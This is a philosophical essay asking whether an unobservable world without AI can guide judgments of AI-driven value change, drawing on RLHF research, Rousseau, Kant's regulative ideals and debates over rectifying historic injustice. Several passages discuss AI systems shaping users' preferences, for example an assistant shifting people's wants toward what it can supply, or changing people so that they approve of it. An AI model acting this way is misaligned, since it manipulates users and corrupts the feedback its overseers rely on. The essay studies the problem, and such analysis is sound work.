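# Can a world without AI that no one can know guide judgments about changing values?

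## The question: judging value change against a world nobody can observe

AI alignment is the practice of training AI systems to behave according to human preferences and values. Developers learn these preferences mostly by asking people. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to build a reward function that predicts how highly people would rate any new answer, then train the model to give answers that score well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe this as a way of aggregating preferences, and object that AI companies claim to align their models with "human values" without defining the phrase precisely enough.

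The people who supply the ratings already live with AI systems, and those systems may be changing what they value. A model trained next year on human values would then learn partly from the effects of last year's models. A survey in which people approved of what AI had done to their society would also be weaker evidence than it seems, since AI may have helped produce the approval. One remedy is to judge the change against a world without AI, meaning how society and its values would have developed if nobody had built or used AI systems. But nobody can observe that world. The dispute is over whether it can still guide judgement, or whether people should set it aside and compare only the options they have.

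### Values and value change

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. The usual working assumption is that preferences are concrete instances of values, so a system that satisfies people's preferences also honours their values. Li (2026) examines and criticises this assumption in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat values as one of four layers of preference. The others are momentary wants, practical goals, and the long-standing commitments that make up a person's identity, and the layers can conflict.

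A value here is something people consider good, right or important, and value change is a change in those views, in one person or across a society. Coming to think that ordinary people should leave moral questions to experts is a value change, while starting to ask a chatbot for recipes is only a change of habit.

### Why present values are a doubtful standard

Companies do try to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the company's written rules for model behaviour, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. It changed some of the rules where they disagreed. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

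That limit matters more as use spreads. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Some people who don't use chatbots are still exposed to AI. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. These figures measure only exposure, and evidence that chatbots change anyone's values has to come from experiments.

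If such change does occur, satisfaction becomes an ambiguous signal. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system that shapes preferences helps generate the signals it is supposed to satisfy. For example, an assistant that helps people get what they already wanted and one that moves their wants towards what it can easily supply could each please 90% of their users, and their ratings would be identical.

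Values also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and a standard based on values recorded before AI came into wide use would count those changes as damage too. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. Such a standard also risks what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls value lock-in. In the paper's simulations, assistants that keep pulling people towards an old record of their values can stop them from adapting when circumstances change.

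One could instead ask people afterwards whether they endorse how they have changed. Kanwal and Tran include a test of this kind, which uses a person's final preferences to judge the whole path that led to them. They combine it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation. These are needed because the test alone would pass a system that was good at changing people so that they approve of it.

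Using a world without AI as the baseline seems to avoid both problems. Values in that world still change for all the ordinary reasons, and only the suspect influence is removed.

### Counterfactuals and baselines

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. A baseline is the state or course of events against which someone measures a change. A baseline can be historical, such as the values of 2015, or counterfactual, such as the values people would hold today without AI, and the two can differ greatly.

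In a footnote to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) write that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have done so soon after. Edison brought the date forward, but it is unclear whether he made any lasting difference. His effect looks enormous compared with the world before the light bulb, but it may amount to a few years of earlier lighting compared with a world without him. In the same way, a value that declined after chatbots arrived might have declined without them.

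The model that Tomašev and colleagues built shows what measuring the difference would involve. It represents a person's values as a list of numbers, V, and updates them at each step by adding four changes:

V(t+1) = V(t) + ΔV_intrinsic + ΔV_social + ΔV_AI + ΔV_learning

The intrinsic term is small random drift. The social term pulls a person's values towards the average of their neighbours' values, and the learning term pulls them towards whatever values the surrounding conditions reward. The AI term is α(M − V), where V is the person's values, M is the assistant's running estimate of them, and α sets how strongly the assistant pulls V towards M. Since M is built from past states of V, the person and the assistant keep adjusting to each other.

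To find the effect of AI inside such a simulation, a researcher can set α to zero, run it again from the same starting point and compare the two runs. Adding up the AI terms from the original run would be misleading, because a person's neighbours also have assistants and so some of AI's influence arrives through the social term. Researchers cannot rerun a real society without AI. Such a society would also have different jobs, schools and media, so its conditions would reward different things, whereas in the model those conditions change independently of the assistants.

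### Three ways of not knowing

"Nobody knows what people would have valued without AI" can mean several things.

Saying that no one can know a world without AI may mean that an answer exists and nobody has found it yet. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which researchers removed some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those people followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. By using a comparison group, the study gave an average answer to the open question of how such users would fare without the platform. The answer was narrow, though, because everyone in the study still lived among people who used Facebook.

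A question can also have an answer that nobody will ever find. An exact number of people were awake in Paris at three in the morning on 1 March 1750, but nobody can recover that number from any record. The values of a world without AI might be like that. Perhaps history would have gone one definite way, but to observe it we would need a second society that matched ours in everything except AI. Any large population that AI has barely touched probably also differs in wealth, language and politics. Comparisons with such populations could narrow the range of possible answers but never identify the exact one.

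The remaining possibility is that there is no determinate answer. "Had nobody built AI" leaves open why nobody did. A worldwide ban, a failed line of research and a shortage of computer chips would each have led to a different society. The phrase also leaves open what counts as AI, including whether the systems that rank social media posts would be absent along with chatbots. A more precise description would remove some of this vagueness, but perhaps not all. If nobody tossed a particular coin, it is doubtful that there is a fact about how it would have landed, and long stretches of history may depend on such events.

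Measurement adds a smaller indeterminacy. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran take results like this to show that questions partly construct the preferences they elicit. The share of people who "would have agreed" with some moral claim therefore has no exact value until someone fixes the wording of the question, which is easy to do.

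Why we don't know something affects what we can do about it. If the evidence is within reach, research can find the answer. If it is out of reach, people can still argue about which answers are likely. But if there is no determinate answer, even perfect evidence wouldn't help, and anyone who gave a single figure would be choosing it rather than estimating it. Questions about the world without AI probably include all three kinds.

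### Causing a change and judging it

Suppose a man talks with a chatbot about farming for a month and comes to believe that killing animals for food is wrong. His daughter had given up meat that spring, and he had already begun reading about the subject. How much of his change of mind was due to the chatbot is a question of attribution, separate from the evaluative question of whether the change was good or came about legitimately.

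Whether a chatbot caused a man's belief to change and whether the change was good are separate questions. If the chatbot caused the whole change by giving him accurate facts and answering his objections fairly, many people would see nothing wrong with it. If it hid the best counterarguments, they might call the result manipulation even if they shared his new belief. A reader who doesn't know what caused the belief can still ask whether it is true.

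Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw a related distinction between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts change that comes from learning or reasoning with shifts that leave a person's preferences no more informed or rational than before. The paper holds that avoiding those shifts would require specifying which kinds of value change are legitimate. A causal estimate cannot establish which kinds are legitimate.

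A counterfactual baseline suits attribution, because the effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Using the same baseline for evaluation also requires assuming that values would have developed better, or more legitimately, without AI. That assumption is open to doubt. Li notes that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, which would also be common in a world without AI. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competitive pressure has so far steered human history more than deliberate choice has. One of their examples is Japan, which largely gave up firearms for over two centuries but then had to adopt them again, along with other Western customs, to resist colonisation, even though this went against the values of its own elite.

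### An invented case

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of adults in a country believed people should settle moral questions for themselves before AI came into wide use. The government must now choose between two AI policies. The figure will settle at 58% under policy A and 52% under policy B. Assume that both forecasts are reliable and that every figure after the first is for the same survey wording and the same year. Nobody knows what the figure for that year would be in a world without AI.

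Compared with the historical baseline, the figure falls by 12 percentage points under A and 18 under B. Neither number is the effect of AI, since some of the fall might have happened anyway, or other forces might have pushed the figure up. That effect depends on the unknown figure for a world without AI, as a few possible values show.

| Figure in the world without AI | Effect of AI under policy A | Effect of AI under policy B |
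|---|---|---|
| 70% | −12 points | −18 points |
| 65% | −7 points | −13 points |
| 55% | +3 points | −3 points |
| 45% | +13 points | +7 points |

The gap between the policies is 6 points in every row, because the unknown figure cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. But AI erodes the belief under both policies in the upper rows and strengthens it under both in the last. If the aim were to stay as close as possible to the world without AI, A would be better when the unknown figure was above 55%, and B when it was below.

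This arithmetic doesn't show whether a higher figure is better. People who prize moral independence will want it high, while those who think moral questions belong to a shared tradition may welcome the decline.

### Two candidate answers

One answer is that the unknown world can still guide judgement. The world without AI might serve as a regulative ideal, the Kantian term for a standard that directs thought or action although nobody can reach or observe it. This would draw attention to how much moral independence is lost under both A and B, which a choice between them leaves out. If the missing figure is 70%, both policies greatly reduce moral independence, and a government that looked only at the 6-point difference between them would never notice. Considering the missing figure gives people a reason to look for evidence about it and to ask whether a third policy would do better than either.

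The rival answer is that only pairwise comparison, which ranks two available options directly without reference to a third, can guide judgement. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has defended a comparative approach like this to justice, though applying it to AI and values is an inference from his view. The approach is appealing in practice because the government can choose policy A or B, but not a world in which nobody built AI. If it has good reason to want more people to settle moral questions for themselves, and the policies are otherwise alike, then 58% is better than 52% whatever the figure would have been without AI.

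## Rousseau and Kant on standards that may never exist

Philosophers judged societies against conditions that nobody could observe long before AI existed. In the preface to his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau acknowledges that the natural human condition he is trying to understand no longer exists, perhaps never existed and probably never will. He insists that people still need an accurate notion of it to judge their present condition. In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gives a much fuller account of how a standard can guide people when nothing in experience matches it, and in a later essay he uses such a standard to test laws.

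### Rousseau's natural condition

Rousseau wrote the *Discourse* for an essay prize offered by the Academy of Dijon, which had asked where inequality comes from and whether natural law authorises it. He distinguished natural inequality (differences of age, health, strength and mind) from political inequality (the wealth, honour and power that some people enjoy at the expense of others). A defender of the existing order could say that the rich and powerful are the stronger and cleverer. To test that claim, Rousseau wanted to know what people would be like if they had never lived in society.

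Rousseau could not observe natural man, because everyone he could study had grown up among other people. In the preface to the *Discourse*, he asks what experiments would reveal natural man and how anyone could carry them out within society. He compares the human soul to a statue of the sea god Glaucus, which time, sea and storms had worn until it looked more like a wild beast than a god. His argument does not depend on an undamaged original having existed, although the comparison suggests that one did. Early in the *Discourse* he sets the facts aside as irrelevant to the question and calls his reasoning hypothetical and conditional.

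Rousseau starts with people as they are and removes whatever he thinks only society could have given them, including language, property, lasting families and concern for reputation. That leaves a solitary animal with few needs, who wants to stay alive, dislikes seeing others suffer and is able to learn. He then adds back what he removed, one step at a time. People build huts and settle near each other. They begin to compare themselves with their neighbours and to want esteem. They take up farming and metalworking and divide the land, and eventually the rich persuade the poor to accept laws that protect everybody's property but mostly benefit property owners. By the end, differences in wealth and rank far exceed what differences in body or mind could explain. Rousseau concludes that such inequality is contrary to natural right, and his last example is a handful of people with more luxuries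 than they can use while the hungry majority lacks necessities.

Rousseau uses the natural condition as a baseline, not a goal. He thinks people were happiest later, in the early settlements of huts, and in a note he rejects the suggestion that they should destroy society and go back to live in the forests with the bears. The baseline serves mainly to separate what society has added from what people would have had anyway. To condemn the additions, he also needs his claim about natural right.

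An obvious objection is that Rousseau fills the natural condition with his own preferences. Thomas Hobbes had used a similar method in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagined people without a government and concluded that they would live in rivalry, distrust and violence. Rousseau accused earlier philosophers, including Hobbes, of describing civilised people and calling them natural. But a follower of Hobbes could make the same complaint about Rousseau, who keeps pity and removes vanity, which suits his attack on fashionable society. Rousseau cites travellers' reports and comparisons with animals, but the peoples in those reports also lived in societies, and he had already said that his case did not rest on facts.

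How much this objection weakens Rousseau's argument depends on what he is trying to show. To answer someone who says that rank and wealth merely reflect natural differences, he needs only a credible account of how society could have produced them, because that gives the natural explanation a rival. To show that people are peaceful and content by nature, he needs the account to be true. The objection is strong here because he has no rule for deciding what to subtract that a reader with different preferences would have to accept.

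### Ideas that no experience can supply

Kant tries to show that people can use a rule to derive some standards that can never be met. He complains that philosophers use the word "idea" for any thought, even for the colour red, and returns to what he takes to be Plato's meaning, a concept that nothing in experience ever fully matches. He does not adopt Plato's view that ideas are originals that exist in their own right.

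People form these concepts by taking an ordinary habit of inference to its limit. Kant's example begins with "Caius is mortal". Someone could learn this from experience alone, but a person who wants to know why it is true will look for something more general, such as that all humans are mortal, and can then ask why that is true. Each answer depends on a further condition, and the habit amounts to a rule to always look for that condition. Anyone who keeps following the rule will eventually think of all the conditions together. This complete set cannot depend on anything further, because any further condition would already belong to it. Kant therefore calls it "the unconditioned", and an idea of reason is a concept of such a totality.

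No experience can supply what Kant calls an idea, as the search for causes shows. An investigator who finds the cause of a fire can look for the cause of that cause, and so on. However long she continues, she will have found a limited number of causes and can ask for another, so she never observes the whole series. Kant calls the concept of this whole the idea of the world. His other ideas include the concepts of the soul as the single subject of all a person's thoughts and of God as the single ground of everything there is.

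People easily confuse a rule for investigating with a claim about what there is to find. In Jonathan Bennett's modern rewording, Kant describes such rules as advice or commands that look like statements of fact. For example, "Look for the cause of each cause" is good advice however many causes there are, but following it does not establish that the complete series of causes exists.

### Regulative and constitutive use

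Kant distinguishes two uses of the same idea of reason. People use it constitutively when they take it to describe an object they could know, and regulatively when they take it as a rule for organising and extending what they learn from experience. Kant holds that no idea of reason allows constitutive use, but that people cannot do without regulative use. A critic who shows that nothing in experience corresponds to an idea has therefore refuted only its constitutive use.

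Kant illustrates the difference with psychology. People seem to have many separate mental powers, including imagination, memory and wit. He tells investigators to compare these powers and ask whether some of them are really the same. Memory, for instance, might be imagination combined with consciousness. The idea of a single fundamental power behind all the others guides the comparison. Kant says people should look for such a power, but he doesn't claim that it exists. Each reduction they make is a real discovery, even if they never find a single power.

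In Kant's example from astronomy, observers at first took the orbits of the planets to be circles. When they noticed deviations, they looked for a rule that would explain how a circle could vary by small degrees, and this led them to the ellipse. Comets strayed further, so astronomers supposed that they moved along parabolas, which look the same as very long ellipses. Treating all these paths as related led them to a single cause, gravitation. Kant says that people follow ideas like this one asymptotically, getting ever closer without arriving. Astronomers did not need to see all of nature as a single system to discover that planets and comets belong to the same part of it.

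Kant points out that nobody ever finds perfectly pure earth, water or air, but he thinks chemists still need these concepts to work out how much each substance contributes to an effect. A chemist who knows how pure water would behave can attribute the rest of a sample's behaviour to whatever is mixed with it, even though pure water does not exist. But the example is flawed, because within a few years chemists had given up the theory that water and air are basic substances, which Kant could hardly have foreseen. An idea can organise research around the wrong divisions, and people find this out only by checking whether the research is making progress.

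Kant admits that some regulative principles are vague. Under one of them, naturalists should expect intermediate forms between any two species. This principle gives their search a direction but, as he notes, no criterion for how far to carry it or how to conduct it.

### The focus imaginarius

Kant's best-known picture of regulative use comes from optics. He compares the rules people follow in their inquiries to lines that converge on one point, which he calls a *focus imaginarius*, or imaginary focus. The point lies outside all possible experience, but the lines seem to start from it, just as objects in a mirror seem to be behind the glass.

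Suppose a driver sees a lorry in her rear-view mirror. Light from the lorry reflects off the mirror into her eyes, but she sees it as if it had travelled in a straight line, so the lorry appears to be beyond the mirror. The reflected rays, extended backwards through the glass, would meet at a point where there is no lorry and no light from one. The image is in the wrong place, but she needs it to see what is behind her while facing forwards. She makes a mistake only if she takes the image for a lorry in front of her and brakes to avoid it.

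In the same way, Kant thinks that people can arrange everything they know about nature as though it all came from a single source. This leads them to look for connections they have not yet observed. They go wrong if they claim to have discovered this source.

The comparison has a limit, because the driver can turn round and check that the lorry is there, but nobody can check an idea of reason that way. People can check only what they find with its help, such as whether a comet follows the predicted path.

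### Reasoning "as if"

Kant uses the phrase "as if" to give instructions for inquiry. He tells psychologists to connect a person's thoughts and feelings as if they all belonged to one simple and lasting thing. He tells investigators of nature to trace causes as if the series had no first member, and to look for order as if a supreme intelligence had arranged everything. Kant calls the last of these ideas heuristic, meaning that it helps people investigate the objects they experience but does not show what its own object is like. He also distinguishes between assuming something absolutely and assuming it relative to a purpose. A naturalist may suppose a wise author of nature in order to study nature, but this does not entitle him to say he knows that one exists.

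Kant's account of the Earth's shape shows how we can ask about a purpose without using one as an explanation. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator. Someone who studies the Earth as if it had a wise author will ask what the bulge is good for, and Kant answers that it keeps the rise of continents and mountains from noticeably shifting the Earth's axis. Asking about a purpose led to this discovery about the axis, but Kant explains the origin of the bulge by ordinary mechanics, as the shape the Earth settled into when it was still fluid.

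Kant thinks people risk little by reasoning this way. If they expect a purpose and find only a mechanical cause, they have missed one extra connection and lost nothing else. He adds that an anatomist may be wrong about what an organ does, but nobody can prove it does nothing, so it makes sense to keep asking. This is too optimistic, because a researcher can spend a career looking for a purpose that isn't there, and a principle that no observation could overturn gives him no reason to stop. Kant limits the damage by also requiring people to follow the chain of physical causes and accept the mechanical answer when they find it.

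### Taking the idea for an object

Kant thinks that the temptation to turn ideas into objects remains even after people have understood the error, whereas a bad argument usually stops convincing someone who sees its flaw. One of his examples is the belief that the world must have had a beginning in time. He compares the temptation to the way the moon looks larger as it rises, even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. Criticism can keep people from being misled by the appearance, but they will have to correct themselves again and again.

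People who give in to the temptation often stop investigating. Kant calls this lazy reason, a name he takes from an ancient argument that a sick man need not call a doctor, because if he is fated to recover, he will recover anyway. Someone who accepts "divine wisdom" as a complete explanation of why mountains stand where they do has no reason to study how they form, even though the idea of a wise author was supposed to encourage such research.

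Others keep investigating, but backwards, an error Kant calls perverted reason. They assume a designer, decide what it would have wanted and read these purposes into nature, when they should be looking for order in nature and seeing how much of it there is. They may then cite the purposes as evidence of the designer, which is circular. Rousseau is similarly accused of deciding what natural people must have been like and then blaming society for changing them.

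Kant also thinks that the confusion creates needless disputes. Some naturalists look for what different species have in common, while others look for differences. "Look for unity" and "look for variety" are both good advice, and one person could follow both. But if the two camps claim to know how uniform nature is, they contradict each other, and neither has evidence that could show which is right.

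### The wise man and the perfect republic

Ideas can also guide action. Kant thinks this was Plato's best insight, and his first example is virtue. If people took their concept of virtue from the examples around them, it would vary with time and circumstance and could not provide a rule. When someone holds a man up as a model of virtue, listeners judge him by a standard they already have in mind. No one fully lives up to this standard, but Kant denies that this makes it a fantasy, because people use it in every judgement of moral worth.

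Kant uses "ideal" more narrowly than "idea", to mean an idea in the form of an individual. His example in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A569/B597) is the Stoic wise man, who exists only in thought but conforms completely to the idea of wisdom. Kant says that people cannot claim such a man exists, but that he is no figment of the brain either, because they need something complete of its kind to measure "the degree and the defects of the incomplete". A judge who is patient with everybody except her rivals can use this standard to see both that she is fairly self-controlled and where she falls short, even if she has never met anyone perfect.

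In the same passage Kant advises against portraying the wise man in a novel, because a character's natural limitations keep spoiling the impression of perfection and make readers suspect that goodness itself is a fiction. He also contrasts ideals of reason, which rest on definite concepts, with the shadowy images that painters claim to carry in their heads. Those images are blurred mixtures of things the painters have experienced, and nobody can state the rule behind them. Rousseau's natural man, eating under an oak and drinking from the nearest stream, looks more like a character in a novel than an ideal in Kant's sense.

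Kant's political example, at A316/B373, is Plato's *Republic*. Johann Jakob Brucker, an eighteenth-century historian of philosophy, had ridiculed Plato for saying that princes rule well only if they share in the ideas. Kant defends Plato's general thought but supplies most of its content himself. His perfect republic has a constitution that allows the greatest possible freedom under laws that make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's. He expects happiness to follow from freedom and doesn't make it part of the definition. He thinks punishment would become rarer as actual laws came closer to the idea. He agrees with Plato that a perfect state would need no punishment, though such a state may never exist.

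Practical people might object that experience shows the idea to be unworkable. Kant replies that this bad experience would never have occurred if lawmakers had followed the idea. His reply has some force where people could have removed the obstacles, but Kant says only that this may be so, and the defender of any failed scheme could say the same. His stronger argument is that nobody can determine in advance how close people might come to the perfect state, because that depends on what they freely do.

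### The original contract as a test

Kant used an idea of this kind in a 1793 essay, usually called "Theory and Practice", which argues against people who accept a principle in theory but call it useless in practice. Earlier philosophers had often explained political authority by an original contract, an agreement to leave the state of nature and live under common laws. Historians have no record of such an agreement. Kant says that it need not have taken place, since the contract is only an idea of reason. The idea still has practical reality, because it obliges every lawmaker to make only laws that could have come from the united will of a whole people.

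To apply the test, a lawmaker asks whether everyone subject to a proposed law could agree to it together without contradiction. If they could, the law counts as just, even if they would refuse their consent when asked. Otherwise, it is unjust. The lawmaker does not need to find out what anyone's ancestors agreed to or predict how a vote would go.

Kant's clearest example of a law that fails is a law giving one class of subjects hereditary rank over the others. He holds that people must be free to reach any position that their talent, hard work and luck can bring them. A whole people could not agree to bar most of its members from positions because of their birth. The law fails even if the nobles govern well or the arrangement is centuries old.

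Kant also discusses a war tax that everyone has to pay in proportion, but that many people object to because they think the war unnecessary. He says the tax still counts as just, because the war may be unavoidable and the tax indispensable, so it remains possible for the people to agree to it. But if the government made some landowners provide supplies and spared others of the same rank, a whole people could not agree to this unequal treatment, and those who bear the burden may protest.

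In the essay, Kant also considers a government that wants to make a set of religious doctrines and forms of worship permanent. He asks whether a people could pass such a law for itself and so prevent its descendants from improving their religious understanding or correcting old errors. He answers that a contract to that effect would be void. The test doesn't show which doctrines are true, but it rules out any law meant to stop people from ever changing them.

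Kant saw a political danger in treating the contract as a fact. He attributes to Georges Danton, a leader of the French Revolution, the view that all rights and property under an actual constitution are void unless a real contract supports them. This is a constitutive use of the idea in politics, because it treats a way of judging laws as an event that either took place or did not. But Kant went far in the other direction, holding that people must obey even an unjust law and may oppose it only by arguing against it in public. Someone could accept Kant's test and reject his view of resistance, since the idea of a standard doesn't require so much obedience.

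The war tax shows a weakness in the test. Almost any war could be unavoidable as far as ordinary taxpayers know, so a tax for a pointless war can still pass. Kant accepts this because he does not want the justice of a law to depend on guesses about its effects on people's happiness. The test therefore rules out certain kinds of unequal law but gives little help in choosing the wiser of two permissible laws. Sen later criticized the contract tradition for a similar failure to help people compare the options they have.

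Kant also let the assumptions of his time into his ideal, as Rousseau had. In the same essay he denies the vote to women and to men who work as servants, and he sees no conflict between this and the idea of a law that everyone could accept. A critic can use Kant's own test against him, because a rule that shuts out half the people from birth looks much like the hereditary privilege he condemns. But because his test has a stated rule, later readers could show that he had applied it badly, while a reader who disagrees with Rousseau's picture of natural man can only offer a different picture.

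### Fictions, ideals and viewpoints

Later readers have disagreed about what people are committed to when they reason "as if" something were so. Hans Vaihinger, in *The Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911), treated Kant's ideas as useful fictions. For him, a fiction is an assumption that people know to be false, and sometimes self-contradictory, but keep because it helps them to think or act. He distinguished it from a hypothesis, which people hope to confirm. For example, an economist may reason as if everyone acted only from self-interest without expecting to discover that they do. On this view, people should keep the original contract for as long as it is useful, even though it is false.

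Parts of the *Critique* fit this reading. Kant calls it "a mere fiction" to treat the sum of all reality as an individual thing. But he does not say that we know ideas to be false. In the appendix, he says that someone who denies the possibility of what the ideas of the soul and God describe knows as little about the matter as someone who affirms it. Vaihinger's account fits the original contract better, since Kant was willing to suppose that no such contract was ever made.

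In *The Role of the Unrealisable* (1994), Dorothy Emmet discusses ideals that people cannot fully realise but can still use to guide what they do. "Unrealisable" is a better word than "false" for many of Kant's practical examples. A perfectly impartial judge, for instance, is a standard that actual judges fall short of in different ways and degrees, not a mistaken description of any of them. A judge who notices that she favours well-dressed defendants can try to correct this. Such an ideal also differs from an ordinary goal because nobody could sensibly plan to reach it by a certain date.

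Realists, by contrast, think that an idea refers to something that exists, even if people can never know it as they know objects in experience. They can also cite the appendix, where Kant argues that people could not form general concepts if things in nature had nothing in common, so anyone who looks for unity has to presuppose that nature really has some. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that unity is only a convenient fiction.

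Katharina Kraus (2025) places a perspectival reading of Kant's ideas between realism and fictionalism. On this reading, an idea is a standpoint from which people organise what they experience, rather than a description of something beyond experience (realism) or a convenient falsehood (fictionalism). Two passages in Kant support this. In one, he compares a concept to a place from which an observer surveys everything within a certain horizon, with a more general concept giving a wider view. In the other, he says the idea of God is only the point of view from which people can extend the unity of their knowledge. People can ask whether they see more from one viewpoint than from another, even though a viewpoint isn't true or false.

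Someone who uses a standard would have to defend it differently under each of these readings. A follower of Vaihinger has to show that it is useful, while a realist also has to explain why it is reasonable to suppose that something corresponds to it. On the perspectival reading, they have to show that it reveals real features of things that people can observe. This reading seems closest to what Kant does in his own examples. The single system of orbits was worth looking for because it helped astronomers find gravitation.

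### What a regulative ideal has to satisfy

Kant's texts support a list of conditions for using such a standard, though he never drew one up. The list below uses "regulative ideal" broadly, to cover the perfect republic and the original contract as well as the wise man.

1. People must be able to state what the ideal contains and the rule by which they arrived at it. This comes from the passage on the wise man, where Kant contrasts ideals that rest on definite concepts with images that nobody can explain. Rousseau's natural man has trouble here, because another author could subtract different things.

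2. The ideal must not simply copy the practice that it is meant to judge. Kant says this about virtue at A315/B371, where he objects to people who take the concept from examples. His exclusion of women from the vote in "Theory and Practice" shows how easily an author can break this condition without noticing.

3. People must need the ideal for some judgement or inquiry. Rousseau claims this for the natural condition in his preface. Kant claims it for ideas in general when he introduces the focus imaginarius, and for pure water when he says that chemists use the concept to determine the share of each cause. If people could reach the same judgements just as well without the ideal, this reason for using it disappears.

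4. The ideal must help people to tell actual cases apart. The wise man does this by degrees, since people can see how far they fall short and in what respect. The original contract does it more crudely, by separating laws that a whole people could accept from laws that it could not, without ranking two laws that both fail. Exact measurement isn't necessary, as Kant continues to recommend the search for intermediate species after admitting that it has no definite stopping point.

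5. If the ideal is meant to guide action, people must be able to come closer to it by what they do. In the passage on Plato's republic, Kant allows that the perfect state may never exist, but he expects better laws to bring actual states nearer to it.

6. Nobody may treat the ideal as a known object or past event, or use it to fill in missing facts. The appendix to the Dialectic makes this the difference between regulative and constitutive use, and "Theory and Practice" applies it to politics in the criticism of Danton.

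7. The ideal must leave investigation open, and people must let observation correct whatever they conclude with its help. This follows from what Kant says about lazy and perverted reason. A naturalist may look for a purpose in the shape of the Earth, but he still has to explain that shape by physical causes, and if he finds no purpose he may not invent one.

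## Nozick and Waldron on repairing history by what would have happened

Repairing a past wrong requires facts about history, unlike applying Kant's original contract, where a lawmaker asks only what a people could agree to. If settlers stole land a century ago and the owners' descendants now seek compensation, it seems natural to ask what the descendants would have today if nobody had stolen it. The debate over that question is the closest precedent for judging values against a world without AI, since both compare the present with a history that never happened.

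### Nozick's principle of rectification

Robert Nozick defends his entitlement theory of justice in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). On this theory, people have a right to what they own if they fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it from a rightful owner through a voluntary transfer such as a sale or gift. The resulting distribution can be just even if it is very unequal. Because some property has passed through theft, fraud or conquest, Nozick adds a principle of rectification for undoing these wrongs.

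To apply the principle, people would study past injustices and their effects, then estimate who would own what today if the injustices had never happened. If actual holdings don't fit the estimate, society must change them until they do. Nozick doesn't expect certainty, and he allows people to use the expected value of what might have happened, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

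Suppose a railway company seized Ana's farm in 1950 and paid her nothing. Her only living heir is her grandson Leo. The calculation might look like this, with invented figures.

| What the family might have done | Probability | Leo's share today | Probability × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the farm | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Sold it and saved the money | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Lost it through debt | 20% | $0 | $0 |

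The expected value is $260,000, so the company owes Leo that amount. He would not have had exactly $260,000 in any of the three histories. The payment leaves him $140,000 short if the family would have kept the farm, and $260,000 ahead if they would have lost it. The amount also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chances were 50% for losing the farm, 30% for keeping it and 20% for selling it, the company would owe only $160,000.

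Nozick's principle covers the holdings of a whole society, and nobody could draw up such a table for every family and every injustice. He suggests people might use "rough rules of thumb" instead. For example, victims of injustice may generally do worse than they otherwise would, and the poorest group may be the most likely to include victims of the worst injustices or their descendants. A society that believed this could try to make its poorest group as well off as possible.

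Nozick concedes that this rule may be implausible. But he accepts that nobody can use his theory to condemn a society's scheme of transfer payments until someone has worked out what rectification requires there, unless clearly no past injustice could justify the scheme. So a history that nobody knows can still limit what people are entitled to conclude, even when they cannot calculate what is owed.

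### Why later choices weaken a claim

George Sher argues in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) that claims like Leo's usually weaken over the generations, even if the original wrong was serious. Suppose that $250,000 of the farm's $400,000 value would come from the bare land and the other $150,000 from orchards that Ana's children would have planted and tended. They would have earned the orchards through work that they never actually did. Sher holds that compensation is due only for the part of the loss that follows automatically from the wrong, which here is the land.

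The choices people made in actual history matter as well. If Leo's parents turned down good opportunities after losing the farm, their choices explain part of the gap between what he has and what he would have had. As generations pass, more of the gap comes from both kinds of choice and less from the seizure itself. Time alone doesn't weaken the claim, so a loss that nobody's later choices had affected would support the same claim after a hundred years as after one.

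A critic could reply that the company also took away the family's chance to plant orchards. A chance to earn $150,000 through years of work is worth something, though less than $150,000. This reply weakens Sher's conclusion more for recent wrongs than for old ones, where the lost chances depend on long chains of earlier choices. Sher (2004) later asks how far back claims can reach once people accept redress for wrongs committed ten or twenty generations ago.

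### Choices that nobody made

In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised Nozick's method, arguing that what would have happened without the injustice depends on free choices that nobody made. *Who Owes What?* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the debate, uses slavery as an example. If slaveholders had paid wages, some workers might have invested the money well and others might have lost it, so nobody can say what their estates would be worth now.

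Owners have the right to make foolish financial choices as well as sensible ones. A forecast that assumes everyone would have chosen sensibly describes what a prudent family would have done with the farm, and Ana's family may not have been prudent.

Ana's letters might show that she had promised the farm to her daughter. But there may be no fact about what the daughter would have decided thirty years later, just as there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if nobody tossed it. Expected values would still make sense if each outcome had a definite chance, but it is doubtful that the past fixes those chances. The problem is worse in some cases than in others. It is hard to believe that a tribe would willingly have given up land it needed to survive, but much easier to believe that a family would not have kept the same farm for seventy years.

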